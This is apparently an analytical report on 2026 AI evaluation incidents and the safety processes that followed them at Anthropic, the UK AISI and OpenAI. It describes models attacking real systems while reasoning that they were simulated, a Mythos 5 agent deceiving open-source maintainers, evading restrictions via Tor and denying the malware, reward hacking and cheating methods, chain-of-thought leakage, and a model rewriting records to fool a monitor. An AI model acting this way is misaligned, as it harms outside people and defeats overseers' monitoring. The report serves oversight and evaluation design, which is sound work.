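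Anthropic also ran a different type of monitor on the incident transcripts, one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A rule that treats any outside connection from a sealed test as a violation would not have this weakness. Evaluators should therefore give network traffic more weight than the model's explanation of it.

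The conditions don't specify who checks that a partner has complied, or whether the human who receives an alert works for Anthropic or the partner. If an alert reaches Irregular at night and only Anthropic can judge what the model is doing, the two companies could repeat their original misunderstanding. Automatically ending the run reduces that danger. The conditions also don't require a check for real companies with the same name, although sealing the network makes such a mistake mostly harmless. Nor do they require a way for the model to end a run itself, which might have helped in January, when Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it could not abort.

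The procedure also conflicts with how Irregular works. Irregular typically completes thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, while Anthropic wants partners to probe the sandbox at length before they begin. Irregular also sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores them on the techniques they use, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. The fourth condition rules this out for Anthropic's unreleased models. Evaluators would lose some information about how models behave at the limit of their ability, but after the incidents in July that loss is acceptable, at least for tests on shared infrastructure.

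### What Anthropic's first assessment got wrong

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic argued that Claude reasonably took real systems for part of the exercise because it had been told it had no internet access.

On 9 September, after closer study, Anthropic withdrew much of what it had said. It found two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

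The change is based mainly on experiments in which researchers restarted models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. Those signs should have stopped it if it attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

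In another test, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the run. So the evidence was recognisable, but the model's commitment to its task seems to have affected how it interpreted it. Studies of the model's internal activity weakly supported this. None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew the truth and lied about it, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise.

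The July report noted that the most recent of the three models stopped when it identified its target as real, and called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better. That claim also lost support when researchers restarted the run and the model continued its attack on most attempts, so the original stop may have been luck. Google's main argument that its incidents were not misalignment also relies on models having stopped. Its three stops are stronger evidence than one, but Google has not published comparable experiments.

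Newer models behaved better in Anthropic's simulations. In one replica of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so it is hard to tell what they would do on a real network.

#### Why a company might prefer an operational explanation

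Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the operational explanation it first gave. A company can quickly fix an open connection, but a problem with the model affects the product it sells. An operational explanation puts some of the blame on a contractor and makes the product look safer. The July post also listed ways in which Anthropic's incidents compared well with OpenAI's.

That post already contained some of the contrary evidence. It reported that Mythos 5 had recognised early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and that Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising a real system. A reader could have used the facts Anthropic supplied to question the conclusion, and an outside reviewer with no product to protect might have done so before publication.

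But haste also explains much of the error. Anthropic published a week after it began searching, and it attributes the overconfidence to its wish to disclose quickly. Experiments on transcripts covering many hours of work take longer than a week. The company could have been both fast and accurate by publishing the facts on 30 July without settling on a cause.

The correction suggests that Anthropic was not simply protecting its product. The company revised its view in a way that made its models look worse, disclosed a fourth incident and released the full Mythos 5 transcript. But it had also agreed to give METR access to staff and transcripts, so it may have expected someone else to find the same problems. Expecting an outside investigation can make a company assess itself more carefully before the investigators report anything.

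### A contractor's dependence on its clients

Irregular has about 35 to 45 employees, depending on the source. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies whose models it has worked on, and gives a valuation of $450 million at its 2025 funding round. There are few potential clients of that size, so losing one could badly hurt a firm like Irregular.

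Under the stopping formula, the laboratory in the earlier example should halt a run when the chance of a breach exceeds 0.4%, but a contractor's threshold can be higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that halting gives the contractor a 5% chance of losing a $10 million contract, for an expected cost of $500,000. If a breach would cost it $20 million in lost business, it halts only when the chance of a breach exceeds 2.5%. If clients stay after a breach and the contractor loses only $5 million, the threshold rises to 10%.

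OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would continue to work with Irregular. This may be sensible, since a firm that has just had such an incident knows what to fix and a replacement might not. But it also means Irregular bears less of the loss. The laboratories seem to need Irregular too, which should make it safer for the firm to insist on a delay than the example assumes. A contract could make it safer still by requiring full payment for a halted test.

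Irregular's public statements are consistent with pressure to protect its clients, though they don't prove it. The firm wrote that the shared-name incident revealed nothing particularly notable about the behavior of any specific model. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.7's conduct in that incident reckless, though it had more to lose than Irregular from saying so. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, had said that the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Irregular also left Google's name out of its account. Confidentiality terms might explain that, but no one has published the contracts.

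Because Irregular worked for several laboratories, it could connect Anthropic's discovery with tests at Google and Meta. Neither company seems to have examined those tests closely enough to find the intrusions itself. To use this advantage fully, a contractor needs permission to warn every client about a flaw within hours, without naming the laboratory that found it.

Funding tests through donations would remove evaluators' fear of losing a contract, but not all of their dependence on the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no payment from those companies, although they give it access to models and tokens, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a METR review of part of its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,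 Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of the review's conclusions changed. METR published the terms along with the review, and Irregular could publish the terms of its own contracts too.

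## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with live internet access

AISI deliberately connected its test machines to the internet, whereas Anthropic thought its test machines at Irregular were offline. From 25 to 28 July 2026, some of the models AISI was testing used the connection to act against real people and organisations. Checking the configuration beforehand would not have prevented this, because the network worked as AISI intended and the weak point was the decision to allow access.

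### The runs and their result

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises, with one it already used. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, a Claude Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

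| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If every Mythos 5 run had an independent 21% chance of going out of scope, ten closely watched runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. AISI could therefore have found it in a small trial before starting the rest. The real chance was probably somewhat lower, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent published its account details for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

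The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this is limited evidence that their true incident rate is near zero. If the true rate were 6.6%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none.

### How the access came to be allowed

AISI doesn't name anyone who approved these runs. It routinely gave agents open internet access in its cyber tests so that they would have the tools a human attacker would have. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. The July runs therefore seem to have gone ahead under a general permission based on experience with weaker models.

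AISI also wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. So the tests in which it told models to attack something had the least restricted network access.

According to Out-Law's report on the institute's technical report, AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI explains that it was unclear whether models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends, needed such instructions. Adding a few lines to the prompt would have taken almost no effort, so doubt about whether they were necessary was a poor reason to leave them out.

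Nor did AISI have a monitor designed to watch these evaluations as they ran. It relied on the general security monitoring of its network.

The runs began four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models AISI was testing. AISI's public summary mentions the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't say whether OpenAI's disclosure made anyone at AISI reconsider the July runs.

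By then Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations because of the same disclosure, though AISI may not have known this until Anthropic announced it on 30 July. But AISI already knew its agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic had to search for runs that had it. In AISI's defence, OpenAI had described an escape from a sandbox, so staff whose own sandbox was sound may have thought the warning didn't apply to them.

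### The alert, the halt and the changes

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosted the open-source project. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. By comparison, at OpenAI on 19 July, responders took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping the runs.

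AISI's responders had found an attack on a real project outside the institute, so their decision was easier than the one OpenAI's on-call staff faced on 27 June. AISI's speed is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an ambiguous alert.

The runs stopped within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. If it lasted about three days, stopping the runs instantly would have shortened it by only 1% or 2%. Earlier detection would have helped far more. The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Willison describes a diagram from the technical report which shows that a member of the public warned that the code was malware while the agent was still running. The agent publicly denied it.

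AISI notified GitHub before it published its report on 4 August. GitHub helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. AISI doesn't give the date of the first notice, so some of the people involved may have waited up to a week to learn that a government test had targeted them.

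After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and most evaluations could resume that week.

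In August, AISI promised that staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default. According to Anthropic, such access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests by late October. AISI also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to infer that every solution was out of scope.

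iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for earlier cases by early August. Until AISI finishes this audit, the lack of known incidents in earlier tests is not good evidence that those tests were safe.

### A risk accepted and a risk overlooked

Nobody at Anthropic had weighed the risk in the four incidents it attributes to a misconfiguration, because nobody there knew the risk existed. AISI knew about the open connection, so to prevent its incident, someone would have had to ask whether the set-up was still a good idea.

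AISI knew about the risk, so it could have assigned someone to watch the traffic, told the agents what they must not do, or arranged a contact at GitHub. It had not built a live monitor or written the instructions, which makes its decision harder to excuse than an open connection nobody had noticed. However, its own monitoring caught the activity within days, while Anthropic's earliest incident, in January, went undetected until August.

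AISI accepted the open internet connection but did not anticipate that agents would direct their actions at real people. Its estimate of p in the stopping formula came from weaker models and was too low for Mythos 5. The people the agent targeted had not accepted any risk, so the loss L should have included harm to them.

AISI's agents could download real tools, so they also had less reason to think that everything online was fake than Claude had in the Irregular tests, where the prompt was false. iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent considered it more likely that GitHub was real, but the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers it had found were part of the exercise.

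*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

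A reviewer therefore can't count on a model to hold back once it recognises a real target. AISI (2026) likewise concludes in its follow-up to the incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What to require before a live run

Before running a test with live internet access, the evaluation team should have to name a measurement that it cannot make offline. Needing to download tools doesn't qualify if staff can copy them into the sandbox beforehand. AISI's July comparison probably didn't qualify either, since both ranges could have used the same local copy. Evaluators can test deception on simulated people or consenting volunteers.

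Simulations, including those in Anthropic's experiments, leave doubt about how a model would act on a real network, which is a serious argument against relying on them. The July incident removed some of that doubt, but evaluators can't deliberately repeat it without putting people who haven't agreed to take part at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

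If the team does need live access, the reviewer should ask for a list of permitted destinations. In October, American agencies recommended a strict list and a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A list alone would not have been enough in July, because it would probably have included GitHub, an obvious place to get tools. The gateway should also limit what agents can do at each site, for example allowing them to download files but not to create accounts or post. That would have blocked the attack on the open-source project and stopped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, which, iTnews reports, registered accounts with six outside providers. Agents might still find a flaw in the gateway, as they did in OpenAI's package server, so a local copy is safer whenever it is good enough.

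Somebody also has to watch the run. One person can't read the output of dozens of agents, so an automatic monitor should detect activity outside the scope and alert a person who knows the test and has the authority to stop it. The team should start with a small batch, perhaps ten runs, and review those before starting more. If the monitor fails, the runs should stop until it works again. Anthropic sets a similar condition for tests that need the internet.

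The team should use a harmless run, preferably at night, to test its method of stopping the agent and measure how long it takes. Accounts, messages and uploaded files remain online after the agent's process ends, so the test should also include closing an account and removing a file from an outside service.

The reviewer should also ask how the team would reach anyone affected. If the list of destinations is short, the team can find a security contact at each one before it starts, but it can't prepare for everybody. The Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected developers for its targets because of chance matches in keywords and internet names, according to iTnews, and nobody could have listed them in advance. The platform could still pass on a warning, as GitHub did, but the team should have to send the platform that warning within hours.

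Finally, the approval should name the model and the person who accepted the risk, and it should lapse when a stronger model arrives. AISI's July runs might have failed this requirement before any of the others, because AISI had based its judgement on earlier models.

### What a public body stands to gain and lose

AISI has no product to release, and the July runs compared two test ranges, so a delay of a few days to set up monitoring would probably have done little harm. Habit, as in the Challenger case, explains the decision better than deadline pressure does. AISI kept the same rule about internet access while the models became more capable, so staff could follow normal practice while taking a growing risk.

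The institute has other reasons to favour permissive tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Its results have to be useful enough for companies to keep cooperating and for ministers to keep funding it. A test that underestimates what a model can do would be useful to neither group, and open internet access makes underestimation less likely.

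Uncertain access can also create something like a deadline, because a tester who might soon lose a model has a reason to run every test now. In October, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. AISI had written in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These reports came after July, so they can't explain the incident.

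Dependence on companies can also make AISI's tests safer, because a developer can require containment as a condition of access, as Anthropic did in August. AISI cannot impose similar conditions on the developers' own tests. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it wants to contribute expertise and is not seeking to mandate requirements.

A company whose model attacks an outsider may want to keep quiet, as Google did for months. AISI published within a week and named both models, although it needs the goodwill of both developers. Disclosure is easier for AISI because its job is to publish evidence of dangerous behavior, and even its own accident counts as a finding. But this also gives AISI a reason to present a failure of containment as a success. It called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and described the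 evaluation as controlled, though it acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior. The word "controlled" overstates AISI's oversight of the test, since agents acted against real people for about three days before anyone at the institute noticed.

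## Anthropic's freeze and recertification of training environments

AISI's July tests went ahead under an old permission that nobody had revisited. Anthropic did review its training environments, the automatically scored tasks it uses to train models, but by spring 2026 its staff were producing them faster than they could be vetted. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass it before reuse.

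All the figures on the freeze come from Anthropic. Even Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed part of the company's August risk report for METR, worked only from that report.

### How a flawed environment teaches a model to cheat

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, so an environment that rewards cheating teaches the model to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment that researchers deliberately built with this flaw, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A correct program fails these tests, but the model can pass by ending the program before they run, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the answers they accept.

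Impossible tasks are the worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats in 1% of its attempts and is rewarded every time it does. If half its honest attempts succeed, only about 2% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If the task is impossible, no honest attempt succeeds, so training reinforces only cheating.

Clear instructions don't reliably prevent this. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) argues that ordinary task feedback can reinforce rule violations even when the model has been told the rules, and that the model may do more real work at the same time. A team that sees both scores and real output rising could easily miss the violations.

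Learning to reward hack can also affect a model's behavior on other tasks. Anthropic showed in 2025 that models misbehaved in unrelated situations after learning to reward hack in its training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, found some of the same effect outside a company's production training. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to prevent the spread by also training models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. This didn't work, which leaves repairing the environments as the safer option.

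A flawed environment may do no damage during training. The harm comes later, when the model repeats a habit it learned there in a capability evaluation that another team runs, perhaps with the safeguards off. The person who built the environment may never hear about it, and their share of the loss, b in the stopping formula, is close to zero.

### The review before the freeze

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and it then started building tools to catch reward hacking. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. A person had to judge each environment the review flagged.

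Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update describes how this worked for Claude Mythos Preview. Before training, Anthropic checked for possible reward hacks and for tasks whose instructions and scoring disagreed. It ran a second check for environments in which gaining power or resources would help a model score well. Staff read the environments that ranked highest on the second check and found nothing concerning. During training, monitors examined episodes (single attempts at a task).

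Anthropic had not measured how well the checks before training worked, though it knew they had caught numerous faults and missed some. It tested a key part of the monitoring during training on a set of realistic reward hacks, and the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It was unreliable on hacks in which a model did only the part of a task that would count towards the score, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that it convinced the model grading it. These hacks look much like ordinary poor work, so a human reviewer might overlook them too. The 90% figure covers only the kinds of cheating that Anthropic already knew about.

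Monitoring can at least limit the damage when someone acts on it. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks with no mention of one. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff went back to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

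Anthropic lost three days because it noticed the problem within about three days. If it had taken a month, it would have had to repeat a month of training or keep a model with known bad behaviors. Frequent checks make it easier to decide to stop because they keep D, the loss from a halt, small. Predicting problems before training could reduce D further. *SimHack* (2026) is an attempt to forecast detectable reward hacking before training begins, and reviewers could use a reliable forecast to choose which environments to read first.

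By spring, reward hacks and misconfigurations were appearing faster than Anthropic could filter or fix them. The company had automated the search for problems, but a person still had to judge each flagged case. Producing environments faster therefore meant either a longer queue or less time for each case.

#### Reasoning that leaked into the score

Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. If that reasoning affects the score, a model can learn to write whatever scores well and leave out its real reasons. For Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the reasoning in about 8% of episodes. These episodes involved office work, using graphical programs, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

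Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such leaks make it harder to know how aligned current models are, because a model might misbehave on purpose while its written reasoning suggests an innocent mistake. Later models trained on that reasoning could pick up the same fault. Redwood doesn't treat the leaks as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company's risk report relied little on being able to read models' reasoning. The leaks matter more for evaluations, where staff read that reasoning to decide whether a run is safe.

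### A month without changes

The freeze stopped changes to the environments Anthropic used to train its production models. The company doesn't say whether training continued in the existing environments. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software, while the environment owners, the staff responsible for individual environments, tested and repaired their own.

Every environment and its scoring now had to follow an agreed specification, which came with technical protection against accidental training on the chain of thought. A common format makes automatic checking much easier, because one test can cover every environment that follows it. Anthropic had traced the leaks to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up. Without a specification, owners repairing their environments one at a time would probably have left many of these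 shared faults in place.

Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass it before entering another training run. This separates the repair from the approval, which is useful because an environment's owner knows best how the task should work but also wants it back in use. Anthropic has not said who grants the approval or whether an owner can appeal.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share that rewarded cheating was probably lower. Either the earlier review had missed these faults, or staff had not yet dealt with its warnings.

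Later figures on leaked reasoning suggest some improvement. According to Webull's summary of the August risk report, reasoning leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. The figure for Mythos Preview was about 8%, but 2.7% is a lower bound and Anthropic hasn't said how much of the newer models' training came before the freeze. The summary also mentions a bug in the training data that taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviors it was supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic caught the bug during training.

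A freeze also makes it easier for owners to admit that an environment needs work. In an ordinary week, an owner who withdraws an environment for repairs falls behind colleagues who keep theirs in use. During a freeze, owners lose little by doing so because nobody can make changes, and Anthropic had explicitly asked them to spend the time on testing and repairs. But a month-long freeze delays sound changes as well as faulty ones, so a company can't use it every time the queue gets long.

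### Why reviewers dismiss true flags

Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why. The reviewers may have been careless, but careful reviewers could make the same mistakes when working through a long queue of mostly false flags.

Suppose that a monitor checks 5,000 environments a month and that 100 of them are flawed (all numbers here are invented). It flags 90 of the flawed environments and 980 (20%) of the 4,900 sound ones. Of the 1,070 flags that reviewers get, 8% are correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 92% of the time.

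A careful review takes 30 minutes, but the reviewers have only 270 hours between them, or about 15 minutes per flag. Suppose that a careful review recognises 90% of the true flags and a hurried one 70%. The hurried reviewers dismiss 27 of the 90 true flags, compared with 9 if they had enough time. Together with the 10 that the monitor missed, that leaves 37 of the 100 flawed environments in training.

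| Change to the example | Flags per month | Share that are true | Time per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 | 8% | 15 minutes |
| Half as many false alarms | 580 | 16% | 28 minutes |
| Twice as many reviewers | 1,070 | 8% | 30 minutes |
| Twice as many environments | 2,140 | 8% | 8 minutes |

Halving the false alarms gives reviewers almost as much extra time for each flag as doubling the number of reviewers would, and it makes each flag more believable. Anthropic plans to improve the precision of its monitors with help from environment owners. This is sensible because the owners can explain why a harmless task looks suspicious, although they also have a reason to argue that their own environments are harmless.

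The company is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Stricter criteria take longer to apply, so on their own they would lengthen the queue. If the reviewers in the example spent the full 30 minutes on every flag, they would finish 540 a month and leave 530 waiting. The effect of that backlog depends on whether flagged environments stay in training while they await review. If they stay, the model keeps learning from the flawed ones, but removing them temporarily deprives the company of many sound ones. During the freeze, Anthropic kept flagged environments out of training until they were repaired.

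Growth makes the problem worse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast in November as a year earlier. If the production of environments also doubled while staff and monitors stayed the same, reviewers would have half as much time for each flag, as in the last row of the table.

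Reviewers may have an incentive to dismiss flags even when they have enough time to check them. Confirming a flag makes work for a colleague, who may object, while dismissing a correct flag usually has no visible result. The model's later misbehavior is hard to trace to one environment among thousands.

Anthropic could measure this by slipping environments with known faults into the queue. If it planted 20 in the example, hurried reviewers would dismiss about six and careful ones about two, and the test would take hurried reviewers five hours. Checking a random 100 dismissals for half an hour each would take 50 hours and find about three mistakes. Planted cases would also let managers see careful reviewing, which under the multitask model is necessary before an employer can sensibly reward it. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, though, or reviewers would learn to recognise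 them.

### Moving people and changing what counts as finished

The freeze coincided with the company-wide security effort that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Besides reassigning the 150 or so product engineers, Anthropic rotated researchers out of model training to work on safeguards and security. Its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

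These measures changed what managers could judge staff on. With most feature work paused, engineers no longer had to choose between security and more visible work. The exit criteria also give security work a visible end point, so engineers who want to return to product work now have a reason to finish it.

But exit criteria reward a team for meeting them, which may not make the company safer. A team in a hurry to return to its old job can meet the criteria as written and leave a weakness they don't cover, much as a model can pass a faulty test. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria or said who judged whether teams had met them. Its effort also didn't cover evaluations, so a team could have met every criterion while the machines at Irregular were still connected to the internet.

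Some results of the effort don't depend on staff staying motivated and will remain after the engineers return to product work. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to customer data or to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But vetting environments needs attention every week, so a temporary transfer of staff would help with that much less.

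Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of paying lip service to an industry-wide slowdown while they continue to train and release models, and argues that competition will keep them doing so. Anthropic went further than lip service when it moved 150 engineers and halted most new features. But it had its own reasons to do this, since it had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The transfers therefore show that Anthropic will delay products to protect itself, but they are weaker evidence of what it would give up to protect outsiders.

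#### The August pause

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. The April freeze had covered every production environment but only blocked changes, whereas the August pause took a selected group out of use. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready.

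The classifier was similar to the one Anthropic had just built to block escape attempts in evaluations. In training, however, if a blocked attempt earns nothing while an undetected one can still earn a reward, the model learns to hide its attempts from the classifier. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid this but doesn't explain how.

An earlier experiment suggests the concern is realistic. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reward hacks so that the training monitor would be less likely to notice them. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. When the model could make up to 50 edits and learn from the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks rated below severe. Anthropic considered those conditions unrealistically hard for the monitor because it does not train models against it. They would become more realistic if a blocking classifier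 affected the reward.

### The deliberately misaligned model

Anthropic suspected that its failure to remove every flawed environment had contributed to the July incidents. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its flawed environments to find out how they can affect a model. Models had cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and quality reviewers had found that the others allowed cheating.

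Anthropic then tested the model in simulations that drew on AISI's July incident and the Hugging Face breach. The model tended to break out of the simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several publicly available Claude models.

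The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. A model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be a better comparison, because it would separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of more training on similar tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* used such a control for its smaller environment.

It is much harder to tell how far flawed environments contributed to the real incidents. All 80 environments in the experiment allowed cheating, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10% of its production mix, some of it for other faults. Anthropic's September investigation didn't find a single root cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples in training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward such reasoning.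 Flawed environments may still have contributed to recklessness, the other fault the investigation found, which is closer to what the 80 environments taught.

The company also had a reason to like the experiment's result, which makes its spring clean-up look worthwhile. It suspects that the clean-up prevented worse incidents, but nobody can compare its production models with versions trained without the clean-up. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan measured a reward-hacking rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The low rate for the Claude models offers some support for the company's suspicion, although other changes in training could also have produced it.

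#### Simulating the tools

Testing this model was risky because Anthropic had made it more willing to attack systems than the models in the July incidents. To reduce the danger, the company had another language model simulate every tool call, meaning every request to run a command or use a program. When the model under test tried to scan a network, for example, the second model wrote a plausible reply and no scan took place. The tests therefore didn't depend on a flawless sandbox.

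A simulation suits this experiment because Anthropic wanted to know whether the model would try to attack, and could see that from the commands the model issued. The simulating model generates the result of each command, so a simulation can't show whether an attack would succeed against a real system. It would be a poor way to measure the capability that ExploitGym tests.

Simulation also leaves the usual doubt about how a model would act on a live network, but that seems acceptable for this experiment. The comparison models were tested in the same simulations, so unrealistic replies alone can't easily explain why the specially trained model behaved so much worse.

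Pre-run review could apply the same reasoning to other tests. The reviewer can require simulated tools if the evaluation team only needs to know what a model would attempt. Testing what the model can achieve requires running some commands for real, in a sandbox that reliably contains them. A team with both questions could start with the simulation and use its results to decide how much containment the real test needs.

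Simulated tools protect only the stage that uses them. Anthropic says it used them in the evaluations but doesn't mention them for the training on the 80 environments, which may have run real commands. The trained model also remains after the experiment unless someone deletes it. OpenAI found a version of its prototype still running days after it thought it had shut down every version. A reviewer who approves such an experiment should therefore also ask who can load the model afterwards and when the company will delete it.

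## OpenAI's approval and stopping rules after the breach

Anthropic kept flagged training environments out of use until each one had passed a review. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI similarly stopped every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the runs resume one at a time. Over the following months it wrote new rules for starting, monitoring and stopping runs, and a live incident tested those rules in September.

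### From request to restart

OpenAI set out most of the rules in its August technical report on the breach and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which it published on 18 August. The procedure starts with clearance, in which staff reviewed each paused training run, evaluation or other job separately to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. On 18 August a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work first in the queue.

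The required environment depends on the run's risk. High-risk or untrusted code has to run in a sandbox built on virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. These runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, such as the package server the agents used in July. Any web pages they need come as stored copies from a restricted service. Other research runs may fetch live pages, but only case by case.

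During a run, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's written reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

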